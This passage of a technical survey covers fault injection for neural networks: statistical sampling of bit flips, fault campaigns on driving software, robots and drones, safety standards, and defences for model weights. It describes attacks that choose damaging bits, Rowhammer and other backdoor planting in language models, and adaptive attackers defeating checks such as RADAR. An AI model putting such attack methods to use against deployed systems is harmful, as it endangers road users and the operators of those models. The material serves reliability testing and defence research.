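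In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues reduced the number of injections needed by sampling in rounds. They began with a small sample, used its failure rate as the new value of p, the assumed failure rate, and calculated how many more faults to inject. For ResNet-20, a first round of 670 injections gave a failure rate of 1.32%, and another 206 brought the margin of error below one percentage point. The one-step method needed 16,625 injections for the same target because it assumes p is 0.5. The number of injections needed grows with p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.013 when p is 1.32%. For a margin of 0.1%, sampling in rounds took about 70,000 injections instead of 1.5 million.

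The failure rate also depends on what counts as a fault. The 1.16% rate is for stuck-at faults, which fix a bit permanently at 0 or 1. Each bit has two such faults, one of which leaves it at its existing value. Only half of the faults can therefore do any harm, so the rate for actual bit flips would be twice as high, about 2.3%.

### Why one average is not enough

Each weight in ResNet-20 has 32 bits. A failure rate of 2.3% across all bit positions could mean that flips in every position occasionally cause failures, or that 74% of flips in the top exponent bit cause failures and no other flips do. An engineer needs to distinguish these cases to decide which bits to protect.

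A sample drawn from the whole network may include too few injections in each layer to show this. When Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues applied the formula to all of ResNet-20 at 99% confidence, only 27 of the 16,625 injections fell in the first layer, so the margin of error for that layer could be as large as 25 percentage points. They then applied the formula separately to each bit position in each layer, which required 4.9 million injections, or 28% of all possible faults. Assuming a lower p for bits that barely change a weight reduced the number to 207,837.

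Even large campaigns can have this problem. Chai and colleagues ran 500 trials for each bit position, which gives a margin of error of up to 4.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is precise enough to identify a very dangerous bit position but not to rank two similar ones. *A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks* (Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2023) found that both a random campaign and a badly designed statistical one missed critical aspects of U-Net, a network that labels each pixel of an image. A properly designed statistical campaign measured how dangerous faults were in each layer and bit position by injecting only 0.07% of the possible faults.

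### TreeFI: grouping faults by value

Flipping the same bit can have very different effects on different numbers. In FP32, flipping the top exponent bit makes 0.01 enormous but turns 3 into a number close to zero. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to reduce the number of injections.

Their method first records how often each value occurs in a layer. For each bit position, it then divides the values into intervals in which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. It gives each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on the size of that change, and distributes the injections according to

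injections in an interval ∝ W × √(r(1 − r))

where W is the share of the layer's values that fall in the interval. Common intervals get more injections, as do those with a risk score near 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

Suppose 90% of a layer's values are in an interval with a risk score of 0.01 and 10% are in one with a score of 0.5. The second interval then gets about 36% of the injections. If 40% of those cause failures and none of the others do, the raw average is 14%. This is too high because the method deliberately tested the risky values more often. TreeFI corrects for this by weighting each interval's failure rate by its share of the values:

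failure rate = 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 40% = 4%

Bires and colleagues tested TreeFI against an exhaustive campaign on the activations of ResNet8, a very small image classifier. The table compares TreeFI with two earlier sampling methods, all three with a target margin of 1% at 99% confidence.

| Method | Injections | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 9,437,184 | – |
| One-step sampling | 740,354 | 7 h 13 min |
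| Sampling in rounds | 979,021 | 9 h 35 min |
| TreeFI | 34,934 | 28 min |

TreeFI identified the same most vulnerable bits and layers as the exhaustive campaign. Its average errors were within the 1% target, and around those bits and layers they were smaller than those of the other two methods.

The paper's headline figure, a 72-fold reduction in injections, is for the activations of DeiT-Small, a larger model for which an exhaustive campaign would have been impractical. On ResNet8, the reduction compared with one-step sampling was 21-fold. For weights, the reduction averaged 11-fold across three models, and Bires and colleagues could compare those results only with the other sampling methods.

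The risk score is a guess based on how much a number changes, and the size of the change doesn't always match the harm. Even a huge negative number does no harm if the network's next step is ReLU, which turns it into zero. A poor score can leave a dangerous interval with too few injections. Bires and colleagues tried 88 settings for the score on ResNet8, and 60 kept the error within 1%. Most of the settings that failed used a very sharp division between safe and risky values. The method has been tested only with single bit flips in FP32.

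### One catastrophic bit in a million

Suppose one bit in a million is catastrophic, so that flipping it alone ruins the model. The chance that 9,604 random injections hit at least one such bit is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^9,604 ≈ 0.0096

or about 1%. In the other 99% of campaigns, the engineer would see no catastrophic failure at all. To have a 95% chance of hitting one, the engineer would need about 3 million injections.

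The 8-bit version of ResNet-18 has 93 million weight bits, so if one in a million were catastrophic, there would be 93 of them. They would hardly affect the average over randomly injected faults. That is reasonable for accidental faults, because a cosmic ray is very unlikely to hit one of these bits, but an attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs only one.

A campaign with no failures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If n random trials produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 9,604 trials that is 0.03%, which in ResNet-18 would be about 29,000 bits. The usual formula for the margin,

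margin = t × √(p(1 − p) / n)

is misleading here, because with a measured p of zero it gives a margin of zero. A program that samples in rounds and stops as soon as this margin is small enough could stop after the first round.

More efficient sampling does not solve the problem. TreeFI was designed to estimate the average, and it used 24,254 injections for DeiT-Small, which has 116 million possible activation faults.

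Testing with random faults and testing with chosen faults can lead researchers to opposite conclusions about the same type of model. Huang and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models could partly correct injected errors. But in the simulated attacks described earlier, two chosen sign flips ruined Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of this type.

### Combining random campaigns with worst-case searches

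Manufacturers who worry about both accidents and attacks need a random campaign and a search for the worst bits, such as one guided by gradients. The random campaign estimates how often a random bit flip in the weights causes a wrong prediction, for example in 2.3% of cases, give or take 0.1 points. Multiplying this probability by the rate at which bits flip naturally gives the expected number of accidental failures.

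A search can find specific damaging faults, such as three bit flips that reduce a model's accuracy to the level of guessing. Finding them proves that the weakness exists, although an attacker would still have to flip those bits on a real machine. If the search finds none, that is only weak evidence that the model is robust, because a better method may succeed later.

Engineers should keep the results of random fault injection separate from those of a search for damaging bits. If a random sample of 9,604 faults contains 111 failures, the failure rate is 1.16%. Adding 100 damaging bits found by a search raises the rate to 2.2%, which no longer measures the failure rate under either accidental faults or attacks.

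The random campaign can still guide the search by showing which layers and bit positions fail most often. But the search should also cover the rest of the model, because a layer with a good average can contain a few catastrophic bits.

Sometimes engineers can test every bit in a dangerous group instead of sampling or searching. Flipping the top exponent bit of each ResNet-20 weight in turn takes 268,346 injections, or about 14 hours at the speed of the exhaustive campaign. This would show exactly which of these bits are dangerous when flipped alone, but not which combinations are dangerous, and an attacker may flip several bits.

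Both kinds of result apply only to the version of the model the engineers tested. Further training changes the weights, which can change the average and which bits are most damaging. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* cites experiments in which differences in redundancy and training accuracy changed the rate of critical faults by roughly a factor of ten.

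## Testing a complete system by injecting faults

To find out which faults cause accidents, engineers inject them into a car's complete system and record what the car does. A test of the model alone would count a failure whenever a bit flip made the model miss a pedestrian, even if the car was parked and nobody would have been hurt.

### Why a large error may do nothing and a small one may cause a crash

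If a fault makes a car accelerate by an extra 3 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second, the car gains about 1 km/h, and the next command corrects it. If a fault instead makes the car misjudge its heading by one degree, and the error persists, the car drifts sideways by 0.35 metres every second at 72 km/h. On a highway, where the lane line is 0.74 metres away, the car reaches it in about two seconds.

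Whether a fault causes a crash depends as much on the traffic around the car as on the error itself. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated car travelling at about 120 km/h when another car cuts in, reducing its spare stopping distance from 20 metres to 2. A fault that raised the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 (on a scale from 0 to 1) at that moment made the car crash, but the same fault would probably have done nothing a few seconds earlier.

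### Faults and measures

Engineers can inject faults anywhere between the sensor and the wheels.

| Fault | How engineers inject it | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded camera | Replace the image with black or white, or cover the lens | Dirt, glare, a laser |
| Biased position | Add an offset to the estimated position | Satellite spoofing, a misaligned sensor |
| Late or missing frame | Hold back, repeat or delete images | A loose cable, an overloaded computer |
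| Corrupted detection | Delete, add or move an object in the detector's output | Any fault that misleads the detector |
| Altered steering command | Overwrite the number sent to the steering | A fault in the controller |

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes an early fault injection tool for driving software. The tool could corrupt sensor data, hardware values, message timing and a neural network's weights. The researchers connected it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in which a network drove a car using one front camera. They recorded how often the car completed its trip, its traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time from the fault to the first violation, which is how long the system has to detect and correct the problem.

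In preliminary results, delaying the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or 2 seconds, greatly increased violations. Later campaigns also record the smallest distance to other road users, because collision counts leave out near misses, which also reveal weaknesses.

### How DriveFI picks dangerous moments

Randomly injected faults rarely make a complete driving system dangerous. In 2019, Jha and colleagues injected about 5,000 random faults into two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, over several weeks without causing a safety hazard. Of 2,400 bit flips in the GPU running DriveAV, 1.9% changed a driving command and about 7% made the software crash or hang. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, combines several sensors and smooths its output, so most errors disappear before they move the car far.

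Their tool, DriveFI, therefore looks for moments when the car has little room to spare. It calculates

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is above zero. DriveFI then works in four steps:

1. It runs a simulated drive without faults and records every variable.
2. It uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable affects the others, to predict the car's next speed and direction if a fault changed one variable at a given moment.
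3. It recalculates δ and keeps only faults that would turn a safe situation into an unsafe one.
4. It runs those faults in the full simulator to check the predictions.

The researchers trained the network on drives with and without injected faults. For Apollo, they considered 41 kinds of fault at each of 2,400 moments, or 98,400 candidate faults per drive. DriveFI selected 561 from three drives, and 460 of them caused a hazard, meaning the car left its lane or came within a metre of an obstacle. Most of these hazards were collisions with a pedestrian. All 561 came from 68 of the 7,200 moments, such as when the car first registered a pedestrian or began to brake. One drive had no dangerous moments because the other vehicles stayed in another lane.

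The paper reports a 3,690-fold speedup, comparing 4 hours of searching with the 615 days needed to simulate every candidate fault. But the 615 days cover only one of the three drives, and the 4 hours exclude the 54 hours spent simulating the selected faults. Correcting for both gives a speedup of about 760-fold, or about 340-fold if the 615 days are replaced with the 272 days given elsewhere in the paper.

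The 460 hazards are about one in 640 of the candidates, so 300 candidates picked at random from the same list would include none of them about 63% of the time. DriveFI may have missed some hazards, since nobody simulated the candidates it rejected.

Engineers can also choose by hand when to inject faults. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They listed the situations in which a braking or steering error would be unsafe, then injected faults only in those situations. This covered more hazards than random injection.

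### Chosen bits at chosen moments

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also targeted Openpilot in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They flipped two bits in the weights of its driving model. To choose the bits, they ranked weights by (gradient × weight)², took the top 100 and searched for the flips that most changed the predicted path. They used simple rules to decide when to inject a fault. For example, they injected an acceleration fault when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead and the gap had fallen below a safe number of seconds.

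They ran four traffic scenarios in CARLA with five kinds of fault, 20 times each. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome.

| Bits | Moment | Too close to the car ahead | Left the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Dangerous | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
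| Chosen | Dangerous | 42% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Choosing which bits to flip made far more difference than choosing when to flip them, probably because a corrupted weight is still corrupted when the traffic becomes dangerous. Good timing mainly shortened the average time to a hazard, from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen bits, because the random flips changed only sign bits, while the search could also flip exponent bits.

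A newer version of openpilot, with a redesigned model and 16-bit weights, still had forward collisions in 27.5% of runs, but no side collisions. Zhao and colleagues used two bit flips because ordinary ECC cannot correct them, although a car with ECC memory could still raise an alarm.

Openpilot also relies on a driver who watches the road. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) tested how much the driver and other safeguards help when faults corrupt openpilot's perception. Driver intervention prevented 40% to 69% of accidents, depending on the fault. Combinations of driver action, automatic emergency braking and software safety checks prevented 19% to 100%. A collision rate measured without these safeguards can therefore be much higher than the complete system's rate.

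### Corrupting what the detector reports

Many different faults have the same effect on the rest of the car. A laser, a dirty lens and a flipped bit can all make a pedestrian vanish from the detector's output. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) altered the list of detected objects directly, without reproducing the underlying cause. They simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights, about half of them with a fault.

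Faults tripled the odds of a collision and reduced the average smallest distance to another vehicle from 8.6 to 7.0 metres.

| Fault | Odds of a collision, compared with no injected fault |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicles | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | 4.9 times |
| Objects shown at the wrong angle | 2.5 times |
| Phantom vehicles | 2.2 times |
| Delayed detections | 1.8 times |
| Objects shifted in a straight line | No clear difference |

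Collisions were still uncommon, since the odds of one without an injected fault were only about 1 in 100. Shifted objects did reduce the distance the car kept, which a test that counted only collisions would have missed. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, because the car had a simplified controller that only chose when to cross. On a busy road, a phantom vehicle that causes sudden braking might be much more dangerous.

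### Real hardware in a simulated world

A simulator usually runs on a powerful workstation, which can hide timing problems that would appear on the vehicle's smaller computer. A hardware-in-the-loop test runs the driving software on the same type of computer that the vehicle uses. A simulator sends this computer camera images and moves the virtual car according to its commands.

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) used such a set-up with an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The Jetson received camera images 10 times a second and sent back commands 100 times a second. Yuan and Kurdahi delayed images until the software discarded them, shifted the cameras' assumed positions, and flipped bits in the processor and GPU.

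With 1% of images missing, at least 97% of manoeuvres succeeded. With 10% missing, or about one image per second, the car successfully followed another vehicle in 94% of runs, took a sharp bend in 89% and overtook in only 55%. Bit flips did the most harm in the control software, less in planning and least in perception, where later stages have more chance to correct an error.

The researchers estimate that writing these tests by hand takes about 12 hours for each kind of fault. They trained a language model to write them in 10 minutes, which is 72 times faster. A whole campaign of 1,000 runs is only about twice as fast, because the runs take 200 hours either way. The generated tests were also too easy in the hardest case, with 10% of images missing. Overtaking succeeded in 62% of the generated tests, compared with 55% of the handwritten ones.

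A team can repeat an automated test campaign whenever the software changes. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a system that does this for a self-driving racing car and includes a module for injecting faults.

### From the simulator to a real vehicle

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) first tested Apollo in a simulator with 16 camera faults and eight LiDAR faults. They ran each scenario with and without the fault, and counted a violation only if the car drove safely without it. Violations included collisions, blocking other traffic, running a red light and failing to arrive. A search program adjusted each fault's settings, such as the angle of a misaligned sensor, to find those that caused violations.

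A tilted camera led to violations in fewer than 1 of 100 scenarios on average, a broken lens in 34 and a tilted LiDAR in 95. Apollo depends on its LiDAR for distances, so sensor fusion could compensate for a misaligned camera but not for a misaligned LiDAR. The search deliberately looked for harmful settings, so the figure of 95 does not mean that a car with a tilted LiDAR fails 95% of the time. In a few cases, a reddish tint made green traffic lights look red, and the car stopped at the junction.

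The researchers then repeated some of the violations with a real vehicle running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved or tilted the LiDAR, or shone a strong torch at both sensors. The table shows how many of the simulated violations also occurred with the real vehicle.

| Fault | Violations reproduced, average |
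|---|---|
| Lens partly covered | 60% |
| Confetti on the lens | 62% |
| LiDAR moved | 80% |
| LiDAR tilted | 82% |
| Strong light on camera and LiDAR | 92% |

Tian and colleagues call these percentages failure rates, but every case had already failed in the simulator, so the percentages measure how reliable the simulator's warnings are. The team did not repeat the cases that Apollo had passed, so the results can't tell us how often the simulator wrongly predicts that a car will be safe.

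### Robots and drones

A robot arm can complete its task and still hit something on the way. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist. In simulation, the researchers blacked out a camera's image or kept repeating an old one.

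Frozen images were usually more dangerous than black ones. For one model, a black wrist image from the start reduced task success from 95% to 21%, and a frozen one reduced it to zero. With the black image, the arm pushed other objects aside in 5% of runs and never pressed hard against anything for long. With the frozen image, it pushed objects aside in 43% of runs and pressed hard for long in 36%. An old image looks normal, so at first the arm moves almost as it should, but its commands become less suitable as the scene changes. However, black wrist images caused more dropped objects than frozen ones if the fault began after the arm had gripped something.

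A real robot arm was tested ten times under each condition. It succeeded nine times with a black scene image and five times with a frozen one, but failed every time when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes, the arm touched something it should not have, which a test that measured only task success would have missed.

*Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) reports tests in which a robot's joint locked temporarily. The longer the joint stayed locked, the less often the robot could still finish its task.

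Joy (2026), a small simulation study in *Alpha*, tested a robot arm that followed plans written by a language model. When Joy corrupted the text of the plans, a format check rejected them and the arm did not move. The arm completed none of these 15 tasks, but this was a good result for safety. The study also shows why engineers should record the fault that actually occurred. Joy requested sensor delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the program had stored only half a second of data, so every delay was half a second.

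*Glitch in the Sky* (2026) describes a fault injection campaign against the failsafe routines of PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. The campaign combines simulated faults with voltage glitches on a real microcontroller to find the moments when a fault can change the autopilot's decisions. These routines should be tested separately because they matter only when something else has gone wrong, and a campaign of normal flights with one fault each might never run them.

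### What standards and rules ask for

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. It lists fault injection among its test methods and recommends or highly recommends it, depending on the stage of development and how dangerous a failure would be. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as those caused by a camera that works poorly in low sun. Its suggested methods include adding noise to sensor signals.

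ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is about AI in road vehicles. Its scope includes random hardware errors in AI components, so it covers an accidental bit flip in a model's weights. Fault injection is one way to collect evidence about such errors, although the scope does not prescribe a method.

ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks and requires manufacturers to analyse threats and rate how feasible each attack is. It suggests methods for finding unknown weaknesses, such as penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a system malformed inputs. Fault injection is not on that list, but a penetration tester could use it.

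The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the UN adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 and that they take effect in January 2027. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety processes, conduct "credible testing" and provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor vehicles in use and store driving data. The Xinhua article doesn't mention fault injection or deliberate attacks.

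Two older UN rules are more specific. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires approval authorities to check how the system reacts when a unit fails, using signals that imitate the fault. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage the risk of cyberattacks.

| Standard or rule | Fault injection | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Recommended or highly recommended | Outside its scope, but safety and security teams must exchange information |
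| ISO 21448 | Not required; suggests noise injection | Outside its scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A possible source of evidence | Not among the causes in its scope |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Not among its suggested methods | Its main subject |
| UN rules of 2026 | Not mentioned in Xinhua's report | Not mentioned in Xinhua's report |
| UN Regulation 157 | Required in a simple form | Left to Regulation 155 |

A manufacturer could follow ISO 26262 closely by injecting random bit flips without ever searching for the two flips that would steer a car out of its lane. The threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 should prompt that search, but only if the team knows such attacks exist.

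### A test plan for a delivery robot

These standards are for road vehicles, so the maker of a small robot that delivers parcels along pavements may have to set its own criteria. Suppose the robot has a camera and a LiDAR, travels at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. It then needs

1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres

to stop. In the test, a foam dummy steps out 3 metres ahead, and the robot must stop at least 0.5 metres from it. This leaves 1.75 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, before the robot has to brake. The engineers set the limit at 1 second.

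They inject each fault just before the dummy appears, so that the last good image shows an empty pavement.

| Part | Fault | Additional pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A shutter covers the camera lens | The robot reports a blocked camera within 1 second and stays stopped until the lens is clear |
| Input | Software keeps resending the last image with new timestamps | The robot reports a frozen image within 1 second |
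| Model state | Software flips two random bits in the weights | After any alarm, the robot stays stopped until it has reloaded clean weights |

In every run, the robot must also start to brake within 1 second of the dummy's appearance and keep the 0.5-metre distance. Either the camera or the LiDAR may trigger the stop, and the engineers record which one did. The robot does not have to notice a harmless bit flip.

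The engineers inject each fault in 300 simulated runs, randomly varying the lighting, speed and pavement, and the robot must pass every run. If it does, its failure rate under these conditions is probably below 1%. The robot must also complete at least 297 of 300 simulated deliveries without faults, because it could pass the fault tests by stopping at every shadow.

In the hardware-in-the-loop test, for each fault, the testers repeat the 50 runs with the smallest safety margins, using the robot's own computer. The limits stay the same, so a fault check that is too slow on that computer fails this test.

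On a closed track, the testers use the real robot and the foam dummy to repeat the ten hardest runs for each fault, plus ten easy ones to check whether the simulator also predicts safe behaviour correctly. The results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate because the testers chose these runs deliberately.

In the attack test, the engineers search for the pair of bit flips that brings the robot closest to the dummy. If any pair they find makes the robot break the distance limit, it fails this test, even if it passed all 300 runs with random flips. The engineers report the results of the random and attack tests separately.

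The engineers write down all of these limits before the first run. If the robot stops 0.4 metres from the dummy, the run is a failure under the plan, even though the robot didn't touch anything. The engineers then fix the problem and repeat all 300 runs in new scenarios, because a change that solves one case may cause a failure in another. If the log shows that the injected fault never took effect, the run counts as neither a pass nor a failure.

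## Tests of defences for weights and calculations

ECC protects data in memory. Engineers can also protect the model, or the software and chips that run it. Random bit flips are the easiest test of such a defence, and a published attack that chooses which bits to flip is harder. The hardest test is an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it.

### Checking stored weights

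*BridgeHammer* (2026) describes a Rowhammer attack that plants a backdoor in a model whose weights are in memory shared by a processor and its built-in graphics unit. As a defence, the researchers compared a cryptographic hash of the loaded weights with that of a clean copy. A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same result. If the hashes differed, the check stopped the model before it could answer. It detected lasting corruption from their own attack, but it ran only once, when the model went into service.

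*BadEngram* (2026), which describes a backdoor attack on language models, also checks signed model files only before loading. That check identified all six arrays that the attack had changed, but it would miss a bit flipped after loading.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model. Suppose each hash takes three minutes and the server starts the next one immediately. If the first weight flips just after the server has read it, the current hash will still match, and the model will use the wrong weight for almost six minutes before the next hash reveals the error. *Sentry* (2025) describes ways to hash a model on the GPU, one layer at a time, but even frequent checks leave gaps that an attacker can use. The system can catch every flip before it does harm only if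 it checks each weight after reading it from memory and before using it.

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) presents a check that is fast enough to run on every read. It divides the 8-bit weights into groups, adds up each group and keeps two bits of the sum as a signature. Flipping a weight's top bit changes the sum by 128, which always changes the signature. Two flips in opposite directions could cancel out, so a secret key determines which weights the system adds and which it subtracts. The system also forms each group from weights that are far apart in memory. If a signature is wrong, the system sets the whole group to zero, which does limited harm because most weights are close to zero.

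Li and colleagues tested this check on ResNet-18 with ten bit flips chosen by progressive bit search. The flips cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%, and the check detected about 9.5 of the ten on average. Accuracy recovered to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128, although the paper's abstract reports "above 69%". With groups of 512, the check made the model 1.8% slower on a simulated processor and needed 5.6 kilobytes to store signatures. A standard checksum would have made it about 10% slower.

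Another test covered an attacker who knew the method but not the key. Adding ten flips meant to cancel out the first ten did not help much, because the attacker could not tell which weights shared a group. An attacker who avoided the top bits needed about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to a smaller model, and a third signature bit could detect those flips.

Liu and Chen later gave the attacker the key and the grouping as well. Two flips were then enough to ruin each of three language models, one to do the damage and another in the same group to restore the sum. Random faults also caused more failures with the check than without it. At their error rate of 3 × 10^-4, about one group of 512 weights in seven has a flipped top bit, and setting so many groups to zero destroyed each of four models in all 1,000 trials. Without any defence, between 0.1% and 3.4% of trials failed.

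The slowdown also depends on what the model is doing. On an NVIDIA H200 GPU, the check added 2% to 5% to the time language models took to read a prompt, because the model uses each weight for thousands of tokens at once. To generate text, the model has to read all its weights again for every new token, and the check more than doubled the time per token for the two largest models.

*SILK* (2026) reduces the extra memory traffic by hiding the check values in the lowest bits of 4-bit weights, so that hardware can verify the weights as they arrive. This raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) hashes the blocks of intermediate results that a server saves for later requests. The server checks the hash each time it reuses a block and recalculates the block if the hash is wrong. Recalculation works only if the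 weights are still correct.

*BARE-AI* monitors activations instead of weights. Circuits in the chip record statistics for each layer, such as the share of zeros, and a small classifier labels them normal or abnormal. In tests on random, targeted and adaptive attacks, the paper reports detection accuracy of up to 98% for vision models and 74% to 95% for language models. Monitoring adds about 10% to the time per answer and less than 4% to the chip's area.

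### Limiting values to their normal range

Another approach is to let the flip happen but limit how far the error spreads. Suppose a neuron multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 0.01, and its other inputs add 1.5. Its output is

0.01 × 2 + 1.5 = 1.52

A flip of the top exponent bit in FP16 changes the weight to about 655, and the output becomes

655 × 2 + 1.5 = 1,311.5

If this neuron's output never exceeded 6 in normal use, engineers can cap it at 6. With a weight of 0.5 in the next layer, the neuron normally contributes 0.76. After the fault, it contributes 3 with the cap, compared with about 656 without it. The rest of the network may be able to tolerate the smaller error.

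The cap does not repair the weight, so the neuron outputs 6 for almost any positive input. If the input is −2, the faulty sum is −1,308.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The correct output is 1.48, but the cap leaves the 0 unchanged because it is within the normal range.

Ko and colleagues limit the error in the stored number. Their memory controller divides possible values into ranges and uses the memory's existing spare bits to protect a short label for each value's range. If 0.01 becomes 655, the controller recovers the original label and replaces the number with a typical value from that range, such as 0.012. It can correct two such changes in every 32 bytes, however many bits flipped in each number. It leaves smaller errors uncorrected.

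In tests with random bit flips, an unprotected Llama-3.2-1B sometimes collapsed when one bit in 10 billion was wrong, while the protected model still worked normally at one in a million. The method needs no additional storage but does need a new memory controller. It could not correct the errors if an attacker changed the range of three numbers in the same 32 bytes.

Software can also restrict weights to the range they had before the attack, but an attacker can choose flips that stay within it. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* reports such an attack on two models that read handwritten digits. After 140 flips, both were about as accurate as guessing, although every weight was still in its original range. Without the restriction, a single flip did nearly as much damage, so a range check would make the attack much harder but not stop it. Range checks protect large language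 models less well, since Guo and colleagues needed only one flip within the normal range.

Range limits can also fail against an attack not designed to evade them. *BitHydra* (2025) flips bits to make language models write very long answers. Restricting each layer's weights to their original range barely affected the attack on Qwen1.5 and Llama-3, whose answers still averaged more than 2,000 tokens.

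### Making each bit matter less

A binarised network stores each weight as one of two values, so a bit flip cannot produce a very large weight. According to *BARE-AI*, binarisation makes networks more resistant to bit flips but less accurate. A flip can still reverse an important weight.

*Aegis* (2023) adds small classifiers to a network's inner layers. For each input, the system picks some of them at random and stops at the first that is confident enough, so an attacker cannot know which layers will affect the output. Engineers also train the added classifiers on a copy of the network with damaging bits flipped. In the paper's tests, an adaptive attacker flipped bits in all the classifiers. This defeated an earlier design that could also stop at inner layers, but *Aegis* remained effective.

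*An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024), a student project, repeated some of the tests on handwritten digits. Training on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered images protected all four models better against a known backdoor attack than training with flipped bits. Because the digits were easy to recognise, the networks also stopped at early layers more often, which makes the exit easier for an attacker to predict. The results may not apply to harder tasks.

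A model's own weights can also store the check bits of an error-correcting code. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) flips bits in one layer at a time to find the most fragile layers. It protects the top bits of those layers' weights with a code that can repair up to 12 flips per block, and hides the check bits in the low bits of sturdier layers. This needs no extra memory but can protect at most about 48% of the model. A secret key determines which weights share a block, so an attacker cannot easily concentrate flips in one block.

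In tests, 500 bit flips chosen by progressive bit search reduced the accuracy of a ten-category ResNet-18 to 10.1%, and the code restored it to 94.9%. An attacker who knew about the code needed 23 times as many errors to do the same damage as on an unprotected model. The checking circuit adds 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator and causes no delay.

Rahaman and colleagues also report almost normal accuracy with up to 12% of bits flipped at random, but they assume that no flips hit the layers containing the check bits. Real memory faults would hit those layers too. Each block has 48 protected bits and 88 check bits. If only the protected bits can flip, a 12% error rate causes an average of about 6 flips per block, well within the limit of 12. If the check bits can also flip, the average rises to about 16, and most blocks could not be corrected.

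### Rotating the weights

Liu and Chen's defence starts from their finding that the worst flips affect weights that multiply unusually large activations. They mix activations together so that none is very large, and mix the weights to match, so the result stays the same. For activations of 6 and 0.2 with weights w₁ and w₂,

6w₁ + 0.2w₂ ≈ 4.38v₁ + 4.10v₂

where v₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and v₂ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2. The computer stores v₁ and v₂ instead of the original weights. An error of 1 in w₁ would have changed the output by 6, while the same error in v₁ changes it by 4.38. Mathematically, this is a rotation. Spreading the activation of 6 evenly over 256 positions leaves only 6/√256, or 0.375, in each. The method mixes the largest activations most thoroughly and needs no retraining.

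The table compares the defence with three other methods. FaR rewires a network to spread the role of its most important connections across others. QuaRot is an earlier rotation method designed to compress language models, not to protect them. The random test used Qwen2.5-7B and counted a trial as a failure if perplexity exceeded 100. In the adaptive test, the attacker knew everything about the defence and tried to reproduce the effect of one catastrophic flip in each of three models.

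| Defence | Failures with random flips | Flips needed by the adaptive attacker | Added time, reading a prompt | Added time, generating a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 1 | – | – |
| FaR | 0% | 1–6 | 149–759% | 51–221% |
| *RADAR* | 100% | 2 | 2–5% | −1 to 131% |
| QuaRot | 0% | 2,714–12,341 | 14–68% | 4–15% |
| Liu and Chen's rotation | 0% | 1,906–12,197 | 5–14% | 0.5–10% |

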